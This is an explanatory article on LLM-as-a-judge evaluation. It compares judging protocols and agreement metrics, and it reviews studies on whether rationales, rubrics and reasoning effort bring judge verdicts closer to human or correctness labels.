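# Explanations, Critiques and Debate in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation

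## What an LLM judge does and how its agreement with people is measured

In LLM-as-a-judge evaluation, a large language model (LLM), called the judge, receives a question with one or more answers and returns a score or picks the better answer. Researchers and companies use judges to compare chatbots and to filter training data, mostly because human graders are slow and expensive. Older automatic measures count the words that an answer shares with a reference answer, which works poorly when a question has many good answers.

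*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave the practice its name and much of its present form. The team wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions, and ran Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two anonymous chatbots. GPT-4, their best judge, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. It also explained its verdicts, which they counted as a benefit in itself. Designers have since added scoring criteria, critiques from other models and debates between judges. These additions make a verdict look better argued, but they don't necessarily bring it closer to the verdict people would give. Checking whether they do requires a careful definition of "closer".

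### One item, five protocols

Suppose the question is "A jacket costs $100. The shop cuts the price by 20%, then raises the new price by 20%. What does it cost now?" Answer A is "$96." Answer B is "It's back to $100! The shop took 20% off and then put 20% back on, so the two changes cancel out. Always check the price history before you buy." Answer B is longer and friendlier than A, but it is wrong.

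A protocol is the procedure that turns such an item into a verdict. It consists of the prompts, the calls to models, any messages between models, and the rule that combines the results. Here are five protocols for the jacket.

| Protocol | What the judge receives | What a good run returns | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | The question, both answers, an instruction to output one letter | "A" | 1 |
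| Rationale, then verdict | The same item, with an instruction to explain first | "20% of $80 is $16, so the price is $96. B takes the second 20% of the wrong amount. Verdict: A" | 1 |
| Rubric and reference | The item, the rule "correctness outweighs tone and length", and the solution 100 × 0.8 × 1.2 = 96 | "A" | 1 |
| Critique | The item and a note by another model: "B applies the second 20% to $100 instead of $80" | "A" | 2 |
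| Panel debate | Round one: the item, for each of two judges. Round two: the other judge's verdict and rationale as well | Two revised verdicts, which a fixed rule combines | 4 |

A language model produces text piece by piece, and each piece depends on everything before it. Under the verdict-only protocol, only the prompt comes before the verdict letter. The model computes a probability for "A" and one for "B", and a program can read these directly if the provider exposes them. The probabilities over all possible verdicts form the judgment distribution.

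When the judge writes a rationale, its own explanation, before giving a verdict letter, that text influences the letter. Working out $96 makes a verdict of A more likely, and opening with a sentence about B's helpful tone makes B more likely. A rubric, meaning written criteria for what earns each score, changes the standard the judge applies. The reference solution supplies a fact that the judge would otherwise have to work out. A critique supplies information of unknown quality. The critic could equally have written that A "shows no working", which is true but irrelevant. In the panel debate, each judge can correct the other or persuade it to abandon a right answer, and if the two still disagree after round two, the combining rule determines the outcome. A program also has to find the verdict in the judge's output, and it fails more often when the output is longer. The valid-verdict rate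 is the share of outputs in which the program succeeds.

The survey *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) writes judging as a function R = J(C1, …, Cn), where C1 to Cn are the candidate answers and R is the result. When n = 1, judging is pointwise, and the judge sees one answer and returns a result such as a score from 1 to 5. When n = 2, judging is pairwise, and the judge chooses between two answers, as in the jacket item. *When AIs Judge AIs* (Yu, 2025) lists another variant alongside these, the checklist, which splits one broad assessment into many small ones.

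Pairwise and pointwise judging both have drawbacks. Comparing 20 chatbots in pairs takes 190 comparisons per question, while pointwise judging takes only 20 scores. Pointwise scores, however, drift more when someone changes the judge model. Pairwise judges also favour answers based on their position. When Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 pairs of deliberately similar answers in both orders, it gave the same verdict only 65% of the time. Newer judges do better on ordinary pairs, but some are much more consistent than others. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) found that swapping the order changed 4% of Claude Opus 4.6's verdicts on MT-Bench and 19% of those of the small model Qwen 3 8B. The usual remedy is to judge every pair in both orders and record a tie when the verdicts conflict.

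A designer can vary many parts of a protocol: the judge model, the wording, the scale, the order of the answers, worked examples, the rationale and whether it comes before or after the verdict, the rubric, the reference, the critique, the number of judges, what each judge sees of the others' output, and the rule for combining their judgments. An ablation removes or replaces one of these parts and keeps the rest fixed. Zheng and colleagues ran a small ablation on ten maths questions, each judged with the answers in both orders. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases with the default prompt, in 6 with a prompt for step-by-step reasoning, and in 3 with a reference solution.

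Many published comparisons are less controlled than that. *JudgeBench* (2024), a benchmark of hard answer pairs, includes one judge that states its preference without explanation and another that writes its own reference answer, analyses both candidates and then decides. These judges differ in several components, so a gap between them can't be attributed to any one of them. Results also depend on the judge model. *ReIFE* (2024) tested 25 models with each of 15 protocols on four human-annotated datasets and found that weaker models gained more from elaborate protocols, so a gain with one judge may disappear with a stronger one.

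### Five metrics that pick different winners

Agreement is the closeness of a judge's verdicts to the human reference, the label or score that people gave the same items. Studies measure it in incompatible ways. *Rating Roulette* (2025) points out that two of the founding papers already differed, one using correlation and the other accuracy. Five metrics cover most of the literature:

- Accuracy is the share of items on which the judge's verdict equals the human one. Some papers call it exact match or percent agreement.
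- Cohen's kappa corrects accuracy for luck: κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe). Po is the observed accuracy. Pe is the accuracy to expect if the judge kept its overall mix of scores but dealt them out at random. Perfect agreement gives 1 and luck gives 0.
- Macro-F1 starts from each possible score separately. Precision is the share of the judge's 5s, say, that are 5s in the human reference, recall is the share of human 5s that the judge also marked 5, and F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR / (P + R). Averaging the F1 values with equal weight makes rare scores count as much as common ones.
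- Spearman correlation replaces scores by ranks and asks whether the judge puts the answers in the same order as people do, from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical). Pearson correlation does the same job on the raw scores and rewards a straight-line relation.
- RMSE, root mean squared error, is the square root of the average squared difference between the judge's score and the human one. Lower is better, and one large miss costs more than several small ones.

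Suppose people scored ten answers 2, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, and three judges scored the same answers.

| Judge | Its ten scores | Accuracy | Kappa | Macro-F1 | Spearman | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh | 1 2 3 3 3 3 3 3 4 4 | 0.00 | −0.23 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Constant | 4 4 4 4 4 4 4 4 4 4 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.19 | undefined | 0.84 |
| Erratic | 5 3 4 4 4 4 4 4 5 2 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.63 | −0.12 | 1.34 |

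The erratic judge has the highest accuracy, kappa and macro-F1, although it swaps the worst answer with one of the best. The harsh judge never gives the right score but ranks all the answers perfectly. The constant judge, which gives every answer a 4, has the lowest RMSE of the three. However, its kappa is zero, because its 60% accuracy is exactly the agreement expected by chance.

Plain kappa treats a miss by one point the same as a miss by three. Quadratic-weighted kappa, common for ordered scales, instead penalises each miss by the square of its distance. Here that reverses the ranking of the two judges, as the harsh judge rises to 0.58 and the erratic one falls to −0.30. A reported kappa is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper says which kind it used.

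The harsh and the erratic judge fail in different ways, and a short derivation separates them. Let e be the judge's score minus the human score on an item, and let b be the average of e over all items, the judge's offset. Write each error as (e − b) + b and square it. Averaged over the items, this gives

mean of e² = mean of (e − b)² + 2b × mean of (e − b) + b².

The middle term is zero, because deviations from an average sum to zero. What remains is

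mean squared error = variance of the error + squared average offset.

The harsh judge has an offset of −1 and a variance of 0, so all of its error comes from the offset. Adding one point to each score removes the error. Subtracting the same number from every score doesn't change their order, so the judge's rank correlation stays at 1 however harsh it gets, as long as scores aren't cut off at the bottom of the scale. The erratic judge has an offset of 0 and a variance of 1.8, so adding a constant to its scores can't reduce its error. This distinction matters for every component in the five protocols. For example, a critique that lists faults may push all scores down, which can raise or lower RMSE without making the judge any better at telling good answers from bad.

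LLM judges have offsets in practice. *NormasTCU* (2026), which presents a Brazilian Portuguese search dataset with document relevance ratings from both models and people, found that LLM annotators tended to score too high, and that those with smaller offsets had higher weighted kappa with people. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports the offset in a separate column beside accuracy and weighted kappa.

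Some gaps between agreement metrics come from which items each metric counts. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges on MT-Bench and found that exact match exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, had an exact match of 0.849 and a kappa of 0.511. Most of this gap probably arises because their exact match leaves out the items that people called ties. They attribute it to chance agreement, but with three balanced labels (A, B, tie) chance agreement is about one third, so an accuracy of 0.849 would give a kappa near 0.77. On RewardBench, which pairs chosen and rejected answers and has no ties, the same judge's gap was much smaller, with an exact match of 0.956 and a kappa of 0.898.

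A judge that returns several kinds of verdict needs more than one measure of its agreement with people. *SCICONVBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of scientific dialogues, compared the verdicts of Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 with people's on 80 cases. Both models reached a kappa of 0.47 on one yes-or-no outcome and a Spearman correlation of at least 0.90 on the continuous scores.

### How far people agree with one another

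People grading the same answer often differ, which limits how well any judge can agree with them. Suppose each person's score is a shared value plus noise that is independent from person to person. If two people's scores correlate at R, a judge that returned the shared value exactly would correlate with either person's scores at only √R. Averaging k people's scores cancels some of the noise. The reliability of the mean is kR / (1 + (k − 1)R), and a judge's correlation with the mean can be at most the square root of that reliability.

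Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, calculated the ceiling on a judge's correlation with human ratings for SummEval, a set of 1,600 machine-written summaries. Individual experts' coherence ratings correlate with each other at 0.559. The mean of three experts' ratings has a reliability of 0.792, which puts the ceiling at 0.89. A judge that correlated at 0.85 with that mean would have almost no room to improve its correlation.

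A judge with little noise agrees with each person better than people agree with each other, because √R is larger than R. This higher agreement doesn't show that the judge has deeper insight.

Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, built a test on the comparison with human annotators. Three experts scored 1,994 answers from question-answering systems as 0, 0.5 or 1, with the correct answer in front of them, and 54 models did the same task. The first hurdle was a Pearson correlation of at least 0.80 with the experts' average, and 36 models cleared it. Han and colleagues did not stop there because, as with the harsh judge above, a correlation can be perfect while every score is too low. For the second hurdle they averaged each model's kappa with the three experts and computed

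z = (model's average kappa − average kappa between experts) / standard deviation of the kappas between experts.

Twenty-three models had a z between −1 and 1 and counted as human-like. Four more scored above 1, meaning they agreed with the experts more than the experts agreed with each other. The second step ruled out GPT-4o, which passed on correlation (0.818) but failed on kappa (0.728, z = −1.55).

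The idea is better than the cut-offs. Three experts make only three pairs, so the standard deviation is calculated from three numbers. The paper reports a human baseline of 0.801, but a model with a kappa of 0.780 has a z of −0.04, which implies that the baseline actually used was near 0.78. The standard of comparison also changes with the model being tested. Llama 3.1 8B, with a kappa of 0.730, got a z of −2.73, far below GPT-4o's at practically the same kappa. Han and colleagues leave open whether their four "super-consistent" models are more reliable than people or just miss nuance. A third possibility, based on the noise argument, is that these models sit near the middle of the three experts.

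Most papers use a simpler comparison, between the judge's agreement with people and people's agreement with each other. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.71 between its judge and people and 0.76 between people, and concludes that the judge is about as consistent as a human annotator. This comparison is reasonable when the judge is measured against individuals, but unfair when it is measured against the average or median of a panel, because the panel's label has less noise than any one person's.

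*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much that matters on three software-engineering datasets, using Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that handles several raters and ordered scales. One criterion was how well a commit message (a programmer's note on a code change) explains the reason for the change. GPT-4's agreement with the median of six people was 0.75, while the people's agreement with each other was 0.69. When He and colleagues instead scored each person against the median of the others, the human figure rose to 0.78. Under this matched comparison, the best judge from each original study fell below the human baseline in all nine overall comparisons, by 0.03 to 0.30, though the gap for code readability could be sampling error. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 were not consistently better than the original judges, and scored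 between 0.60 and 0.64 on the commit-message criterion.

A single overall figure can also mislead because people dispute some items more than others, as *Beyond correlation* (2024) had pointed out earlier. On the most disputed code summaries, GPT-4-turbo appeared to beat people by 0.43. He and colleagues put a held-out human in the judge's place and used the other raters' disagreement to pick the disputed items. The human "beat" those raters by a similar margin, so the lead came from how the items were chosen.

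Measuring a judge's agreement with people assumes that the people share a standard. SummEval has ratings from three experts and five crowdworkers on the same summaries, and Narayanan compared one judge, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, with both groups. Depending on the quality rated, the judge's ratings correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' and at 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'. Each crowdworker's ratings predicted the rest of the crowd's at about 0.62, so the crowdworkers were not guessing. The experts' average predicted the crowd's as badly as the judge did. Researchers who report "agreement with humans" therefore need to specify which humans, and a component that raises agreement with one panel may not raise it with another.

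### Labels from people and labels from programs

Some experiments compare judges with correctness labels instead of human opinion. A correctness label records whether an answer passes a check, such as a known solution or a set of software tests, whereas a human label records what a person preferred or believed. For the jacket question, a program can compare each answer with 96 and mark A as correct, but a panel of website visitors might still vote for B because it is friendly and seems to explain itself. A judge that picks A would then be right by the program's label and wrong by the visitors' votes. Disagreement between people does not limit how often a judge can match correctness labels.

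A judge can agree well with preference labels and poorly with correctness labels. Norman and colleagues ran the same 21 judges on MT-Bench, using expert preferences, and on 350 pairs from *JudgeBench*, using correctness labels. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench (kappa 0.465) and twentieth on *JudgeBench* (0.283), while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.489 and 0.875. Across all the judges, kappa spanned 13.5 points on preferences and 60.4 on correctness, so an improvement in reasoning shows up far more clearly with correctness labels. Norman and colleagues switched off or limited the judges' built-in reasoning where the provider allowed it, and the judges might score differently with it on.

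The labels in *Judge's Verdict* fall in between, because experts assigned them but could see the correct answer. This may be why the experts agreed so well.

The kind of label also affects the choice of metric. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues that kappa is the wrong metric when the correct labels are known, because it treats them as coming from another fallible rater and because its value depends on how common each class is. A judge that recognises 90% of correct answers and 90% of incorrect ones has a kappa of 0.80 when half the answers are incorrect, but 0.43 when only 5% are. Plain accuracy can instead overrate a poor judge, since one that approves every answer scores 95% when 5% are incorrect. Balanced accuracy, the average of the two recognition rates, is 90% for the first judge and 50% for the second, whichever set of answers is used.

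## Whether writing a rationale before the verdict raises agreement

The easiest way to add to a bare verdict is to ask the judge model to explain it. This requires a longer output but no second model or human effort. Results differ on whether it brings verdicts closer to people's, and much of the difference comes from the choice of judge, the task format and how researchers extract a score from the model.

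### The argument for explaining first

The argument has three premises: judging takes reasoning, writing a rationale produces that reasoning, and the verdict is then based on it. The jacket item shows how this is supposed to work, since a judge can't tell from the style of the two answers whether $96 or $100 is right. A model that gives its verdict immediately has to do all the arithmetic before it writes anything. A model that writes a rationale first can put down $80, then $16, then $96, using each result in the next step and finally in the verdict.

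Writing a rationale first may not raise agreement. Deciding which of two birthday greetings sounds warmer may require no intermediate steps. On an arithmetic question, the judge may write that both answers are clear and well organised without doing the calculation. Or it may work out $96, then praise B's tone and choose B anyway.

When the human reference records preferences, the argument also needs a fourth premise, that people reached their verdicts by similar reasoning. This premise is false for visitors who vote for B because it is friendly. Step-by-step reasoning helped GPT-4 in a small maths test by Zheng and colleagues, but that test favoured rationales because its questions had known solutions.

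The order of the output also matters because a language model writes from left to right. In a rationale-first protocol, the explanation comes before the verdict and can change it. In a verdict-first protocol, the judge gives the score before explaining it, so the explanation can't influence the score, although the instruction to give one can.

Developers train reasoning models to write a long working text, which the user often can't see, before the visible answer. Such a model can return a bare "A" after thousands of tokens of reasoning, so a "no explanation" condition in an experiment may still include a lot of reasoning. Many providers let users set the amount through a reasoning-effort option.

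### ChatGPT gained even when it explained afterwards

Comparing verdict-first with rationale-first output shows whether the verdict depends on the rationale. Chiang and Lee (2023) made this comparison in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, with ChatGPT (gpt3.5-turbo-0613) as the judge. They used human ratings of news summaries from SummEval and conversational replies from Topical-Chat, with each text rated on four qualities, such as coherence or engagingness. They averaged 20 ChatGPT ratings per text and varied what the prompt asked the model to output.

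The table shows the Pearson correlation with the human ratings, averaged over the four qualities in each dataset.

| What the prompt asks for | SummEval | Topical-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Score only | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Score only, with G-Eval's evaluation steps in the prompt | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| A free answer to "How coherent is the sample?" | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Score, then explanation | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Analysis, then score | 0.52 | 0.60 |

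Analysing before scoring gave the highest average correlations, but Chiang and Lee did not find either order significantly better than the other. They recommended always asking ChatGPT to explain or analyse. On SummEval, the average correlation was 0.18 higher than with the score alone when ChatGPT analysed first, and 0.15 higher when it scored first and then explained. Most of the SummEval gain therefore did not depend on the score using the explanation. On Topical-Chat, the two gains were 0.16 and 0.10.

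They suggest that a model told to justify its rating afterwards picks one that is easy to justify, and that such ratings tend to be closer to people's. The free-answer row suggests a simpler explanation, that "score only" may just have been a poor prompt for ChatGPT, which would make every alternative look good. With free answers, ChatGPT still mostly returned a single number, as it did under "score only", yet the average correlation rose by about 0.09 on SummEval and 0.10 on Topical-Chat.

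In G-Eval, the method in the second row, a model writes a list of evaluation steps once, from the task description and the criterion. The same list goes into the prompt for every item, and the judge returns only a score. Liu and colleagues, who introduced G-Eval in 2023, described it as automatic chain of thought. That makes the list easy to confuse with a rationale, because "chain of thought" usually means reasoning that a model writes out about the particular item it is given.

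With ChatGPT, these steps gave mixed results. On SummEval, they significantly raised the correlation for coherence, consistency and relevance, but significantly lowered it for fluency. On Topical-Chat, they barely changed the correlation for three qualities and lowered it from 0.358 to 0.311 for groundedness (whether a reply rests on the facts provided). In Liu and colleagues' own results with GPT-4, the correlations with and without the steps often differed by less than 0.02. Chiang and Lee were not surprised, because the generated steps often just paraphrased the criterion.

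### Larger tests found no dependable gain

Results from ChatGPT on two datasets are a narrow basis for a general rule. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) compiled JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets with over 70,000 human-labelled items, covering tasks from the grammar of single sentences to the safety of chatbot replies. It is a different benchmark from *JudgeBench*. The standard prompt gave the judge the annotators' original instructions where these existed and told it not to explain. The chain-of-thought version added "Let's think step by step" and allowed up to 1,000 tokens of output. The team ran it on nine models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B.

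Agreement rose for some models on some datasets, but the team found no consistent improvement. On English-to-German translations, for example, Llama 3.1 8B's Spearman correlation with human scores rose from 0.08 to 0.18, and Llama 3.1 70B's rose from 0.14 to 0.16. On a set of conversations that experts labelled for safety, Llama 3.1 70B's kappa fell from −0.13 to −0.26, while Mixtral 8x7B's rose from −0.11 to −0.02.

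Two features of the set-up make these comparisons less clear. When a response contained no readable verdict, Bavaresco and colleagues substituted a random one, so a prompt that only helped a model keep to the format would also raise its score. They also ran the proprietary models with the standard prompt in June 2024 and with the chain-of-thought prompt from October to December, and the providers may have changed the models in between.

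Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, ran a more controlled test. Their benchmark has 2,205 pairs of answers to 243 instructions in English, French, Spanish, Urdu, Hindi, Norwegian and Yoruba. For each pair, an annotator chose A, B or a tie on five criteria: relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. Twelve judges, from the small Phi-4-mini to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then gave verdicts on the same pairs under four conditions:

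- A joint call asks for all five verdicts at once, without explanation.
- A joint call with rationales asks for one or two sentences on each criterion, followed by the five verdicts.
- Separate calls ask about one criterion at a time, without explanation.
- Separate calls with rationales ask for one or two sentences on the criterion, followed by its verdict.

This two-by-two design varies the grouping of the criteria and the presence of a rationale independently, so it can show whether the effect of a rationale depends on how many questions the judge answers at once.

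Averaged over the twelve judges, rationales raised macro-F1 by 1.4 points in joint calls and lowered it by 1.5 points in separate calls. The gain in joint calls came largely from three weak judges that often failed to return readable verdicts, but failed less often when they wrote rationales. Among the seven judges that returned valid verdicts at least 90% of the time in every condition, rationales changed macro-F1 by 0.0 points in joint calls and lowered it by 2.0 points in separate calls.

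These effects are small, about as large as those from rewording the prompt. The judges' average macro-F1 in joint calls without rationales was about 38, and the best judge reached 49.4. When Mikhailov and colleagues compared three wordings of the joint prompt, the best and worst differed by 1.0 to 4.2 points, depending on the language. In separate calls, the average fell in all seven languages when a rationale was added, but the drop was negligible in Hindi, and the uncertainty intervals for Hindi, Spanish and Yoruba included zero.

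In separate calls, rationales lowered macro-F1 by 4.6 points on truthfulness and barely changed it on naturalness (+0.1) and overall quality (+0.3). This fits poorly with the argument for rationales, because checking facts would seem to need more reasoning than judging whether a text sounds natural.

One possible reason is that annotators called 72% of the pairs equally truthful. A judge that has to write a sentence or two comparing the truthfulness of two answers may come up with a difference where the annotator saw none. But annotators called nearly 95% of pairs ties on safety, and macro-F1 fell by only 1.7 points there, so ties are probably not the full explanation.

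The experiment tested brief explanations. It used one response per judge and condition, and each pair had labels from a single annotator. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro can also reason privately before answering, so they may have reasoned even in the conditions without a written rationale.

Another experiment, in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), removed the explanations from judges that had been giving them. The paper introduced SAGE, a consistency test that uses no human labels. SAGE has 650 questions with six answers each, or 15 pairs per question, and the judge sees every pair in both orders. The main measure is the share of pairs on which the two verdicts conflict. In the easy version, the six answers come from models of very different ability. In the hard version, one model wrote all six, so their quality is much closer.

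Removing explanations made 10 of the 13 judges less consistent on the easy pairs but only 7 on the hard pairs, where the effects varied widely. The share of conflicting verdicts on the hard pairs rose from 41% to 65% for Qwen3-30B and fell from 47% to 35% for DeepSeek-V3. Feng and colleagues conclude that weaker models need the explanation and some of the strongest don't. GPT-4o-mini doesn't fit that account, because its conflict rate on the hard pairs was among the highest (50%) but fell to 42% without explanations.

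A judge can also be consistent without agreeing with people. For example, a judge that called every pair a tie would never contradict itself but would be useless. Across the 13 judges, inconsistency correlated strongly (0.89) with the error rate on RewardBench 2, a labelled benchmark. But that correlation is across different models, so it doesn't show that a prompt that makes one model more consistent also makes it more accurate.

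### A rationale can erase a slight preference

A judge may lose information by writing a rationale before its verdict. A program that reads the judge's distribution over scores can take the mode, which is the most likely score, or the mean, which uses the entire distribution by weighting each score by its probability.

Suppose a judge rates two summaries of the same article, each in a separate call, first without a rationale and then with one.

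| Item | P(3) | P(4) | P(5) | Mode | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary A, no rationale | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 4 | 4.25 |
| Summary B, no rationale | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 4 | 3.75 |
| Summary A, after a rationale | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4 | 4.00 |
| Summary B, after a rationale | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4 | 4.00 |

Without a rationale, the judge's most likely score is 4 for both summaries, but A's mean score is half a point higher because the judge gives A a fair chance of a 5 and B a fair chance of a 3. If the judge first writes that each summary is "clear and accurate but leaves out a detail", it puts nearly all the probability on 4 for both, because that description fits a 4. The means then nearly tie as well, so neither the most likely score nor the mean shows a clear preference for A.

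Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, proposed that rationales do harm mainly by committing the judge to one line of thought, which removes its initial uncertainty. They tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Prometheus 2 7B, which specialises in judging, on items from RewardBench and on the MT-Bench pairs where the human raters were unanimous. Each judge gave its judgment either directly or after writing a brief explanation. When it scored, it used a scale from 1 to 9.

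The judgment distribution was narrower after a rationale for both models, on both datasets and in all three judging formats. For single answers on RewardBench, with all scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's distribution was 0.103 without a rationale and 0.039 after one. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 0.101 and 0.060.

The lost spread had contained useful information. Without rationales, the modes of the two scores tied on 17% of RewardBench pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama. On those pairs, comparing the means was 72% accurate for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama, compared with 50% for random guessing. Across all settings, the mean was more accurate than the mode in 92 of 120 cases.

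Wang and colleagues had judges give scores and compared the mean scores. Accuracy was higher without a rationale in 30 of 40 comparisons, which covered four judges, two scoring formats (each answer alone, or both answers in one prompt) and five test sets (MT-Bench and the four parts of RewardBench). For GPT-4o, the strongest judge, accuracy was higher without a rationale in 6 of 10 comparisons, a less consistent advantage than for the small judges.

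The result reverses in pairwise ranking, where the judge picks the better of two answers instead of scoring them. The table shows percent accuracy on all of RewardBench, using means in both formats.

| Judge | Scoring each answer alone, with rationale | Without | Picking the better of two, with rationale | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.4 | 88.0 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.7 | 79.3 | 74.2 | 68.6 |
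| Mistral 7B | 63.8 | 72.1 | 63.9 | 59.1 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 64.6 | 75.2 | 69.7 | 48.8 |

Dropping the rationale raised Llama's accuracy from 72.7 to 79.3 when it scored answers one at a time, but lowered it from 74.2 to 68.6 when it chose between two. Both changes were larger on the part of RewardBench that tests reasoning, where accuracy rose from 70.2 to 81.9 when Llama scored answers one at a time and fell from 78.3 to 64.6 when it chose between two.

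Wang and colleagues suggest that comparing two answers demands more of a judge, so reasoning helps a small model more than the lost spread hurts it. This seems plausible for Llama and Mistral, but without a rationale Prometheus fell to 33.4 on MT-Bench, well below chance, which suggests that it couldn't handle the prompt at all.

On RewardBench, GPT-4o did slightly better without a rationale, both when scoring single answers and when choosing between two. On MT-Bench it did better with a rationale, scoring 83.6 against 83.2 without one on single answers and 87.3 against 85.9 when choosing between two.

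Averaged over the four judges scoring single answers on RewardBench, dropping the rationale raised accuracy by 6.5 points with means and by 1.4 with modes. The larger gain with means is what we would expect if the rationale did harm by narrowing the spread of scores, because the mode depends little on that spread. But narrowing can't be the only cause, since dropping the rationale also helped slightly with modes. Some brief rationales may have misled the judge.

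Narrowing is sometimes justified, as in the jacket item, where a rationale that reaches $96 rightly concentrates the judge's probability on one verdict. Narrowing does harm when the initial spread reflected a real difference between the answers and the rationale mentions only what they have in common.

The harm also depends on reading just one rationale. Let S be the score and T the rationale that the judge happens to write. The variance of the score splits into two parts:

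variance of S = average variance of S given T + variance of (mean of S given T).

Some of a judge's uncertainty about a score remains after it writes a rationale. The rest comes from variation between rationales, since on another run the judge might write one that leads to a different score. Wang and colleagues had the model take the most likely next token at every step, which produces a single rationale per prompt and completely hides this variation.

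Suppose instead that a program samples many rationales for each summary in the example, that each rationale leads firmly to one score, and that the scores occur with the original probabilities. About 35% of A's rationales would then end in a 5, compared with 10% of B's. With 20 samples per summary, the two averages would differ by 0.5, with a standard error of about 0.2, so A would have the higher average nearly every time.

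This is close to what Chiang and Lee did when they averaged 20 sampled ratings, each with its own analysis. It may partly explain why analysing first looked good in their study and bad in the later one, though the judges, datasets and metrics also differed. Their results at different sampling temperatures are consistent with this explanation. A lower temperature makes the model's choices less random, which concentrates the samples on the most likely scores. Lowering it from 1.0 to 0.3 sharply reduced the correlation for G-Eval's score-only ratings, but in almost all cases it barely changed the correlation for ratings given with explanations.

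Sampling 20 rationales produces about 20 times as much output as writing one. Reading the probabilities of a score given without a rationale requires far less output, but it works only if the provider exposes those probabilities.

### Reasoning effort in newer judges

The explanations in these experiments were mostly short, often a sentence or two. Reasoning models write much more, and their training rewards them for solving problems that way. In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared judges with and without this kind of reasoning. They used three small Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, whose reasoning can be switched on or off, so each model served as its own control. The judges chose between two answers on *JudgeBench*, RewardBench and RewardBench 2. Their choices were scored against each benchmark's own labels, which for *JudgeBench* record correctness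 rather than human preference.

Reasoning helped most on maths and coding. On safety and knowledge questions it helped little and sometimes lowered accuracy. Zhang and colleagues examined individual cases and found that reasoning helped when the judge had to verify something, such as the steps of a calculation. It was redundant when the better answer was obvious, and it did harm when the judge broadened the question to include irrelevant considerations. These patterns rest on selected examples, but they match the ways the argument for rationales can fail.

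The judging format probably explains much of the apparent conflict between the maths and coding result and Llama's better scores without a rationale on RewardBench's reasoning items. The Qwen3 judges chose between two answers, and when Llama did the same, it also did better on those items if it reasoned first.

A judge can score lower when it has too little room to carry out its instructions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) studies judges that look for omissions in clinical notes written by AI. An automatic search had produced a judge prompt while the judge's reasoning was off and its answers were limited to 1,024 tokens. With the same prompt, high reasoning effort and a limit of 12,000 tokens raised the score on 151 held-out pairs from 0.546 to 0.669, with a 95% interval for the gain of 0.059 to 0.189.

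Reasoning seems well suited to finding omissions. A judge can spot an error by reading the note, but to notice a missing allergy it has to check each point in the consultation against the note. The test covers only one prompt, and it changed the reasoning effort and the token limit together, so their effects can't be separated.

More reasoning effort doesn't help every judge, even on mathematics. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) compared Gemini 3.1 Pro at its default setting and at high effort on 200 proofs. The reasoning grew from about 2,400 to 10,400 tokens and the cost from $7.07 to $28.61, but its agreement with the reference grades about which proofs pass stayed at 0.840. Ten decisions changed, and as many became wrong as became right. With so few changes, the test could have missed a true difference of up to about three percentage points.

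Extra reasoning added nothing measurable for Gemini, but its default already included a good deal of reasoning, so the comparison doesn't show that Gemini could grade proofs without any. On another sample from the same study, agreement for the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B rose from 0.72 at minimal effort to 0.84 at the highest. Feng and colleagues had also found that this model's verdicts became more consistent as its effort went from low to high.

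*OSWorld-Pro* (2026) found that higher reasoning effort improved some judgments and worsened others. It compared judges' assessments of computer-using AI agents with human labels. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol identified which subgoal an agent was pursuing with a macro-F1 of 97.0, close to the human figure of 98.4. But when the judges assessed whether a subgoal was feasible, higher effort generally lowered macro-F1 for Sol and another model, Terra, because they increasingly overestimated feasibility. Perhaps models that reason for longer find more ways a task might work, which would bias their verdicts in one direction, like those of a judge that scores everything too high.

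The same evaluation found that some judges did better with no reasoning than with a little. *OSWorld-Pro* suggests this may be because a low reasoning setting cuts the model's thinking short, while a model with reasoning switched off answers as it normally would. A smaller judge at higher reasoning effort also often beat a larger one at lower effort and cost less.

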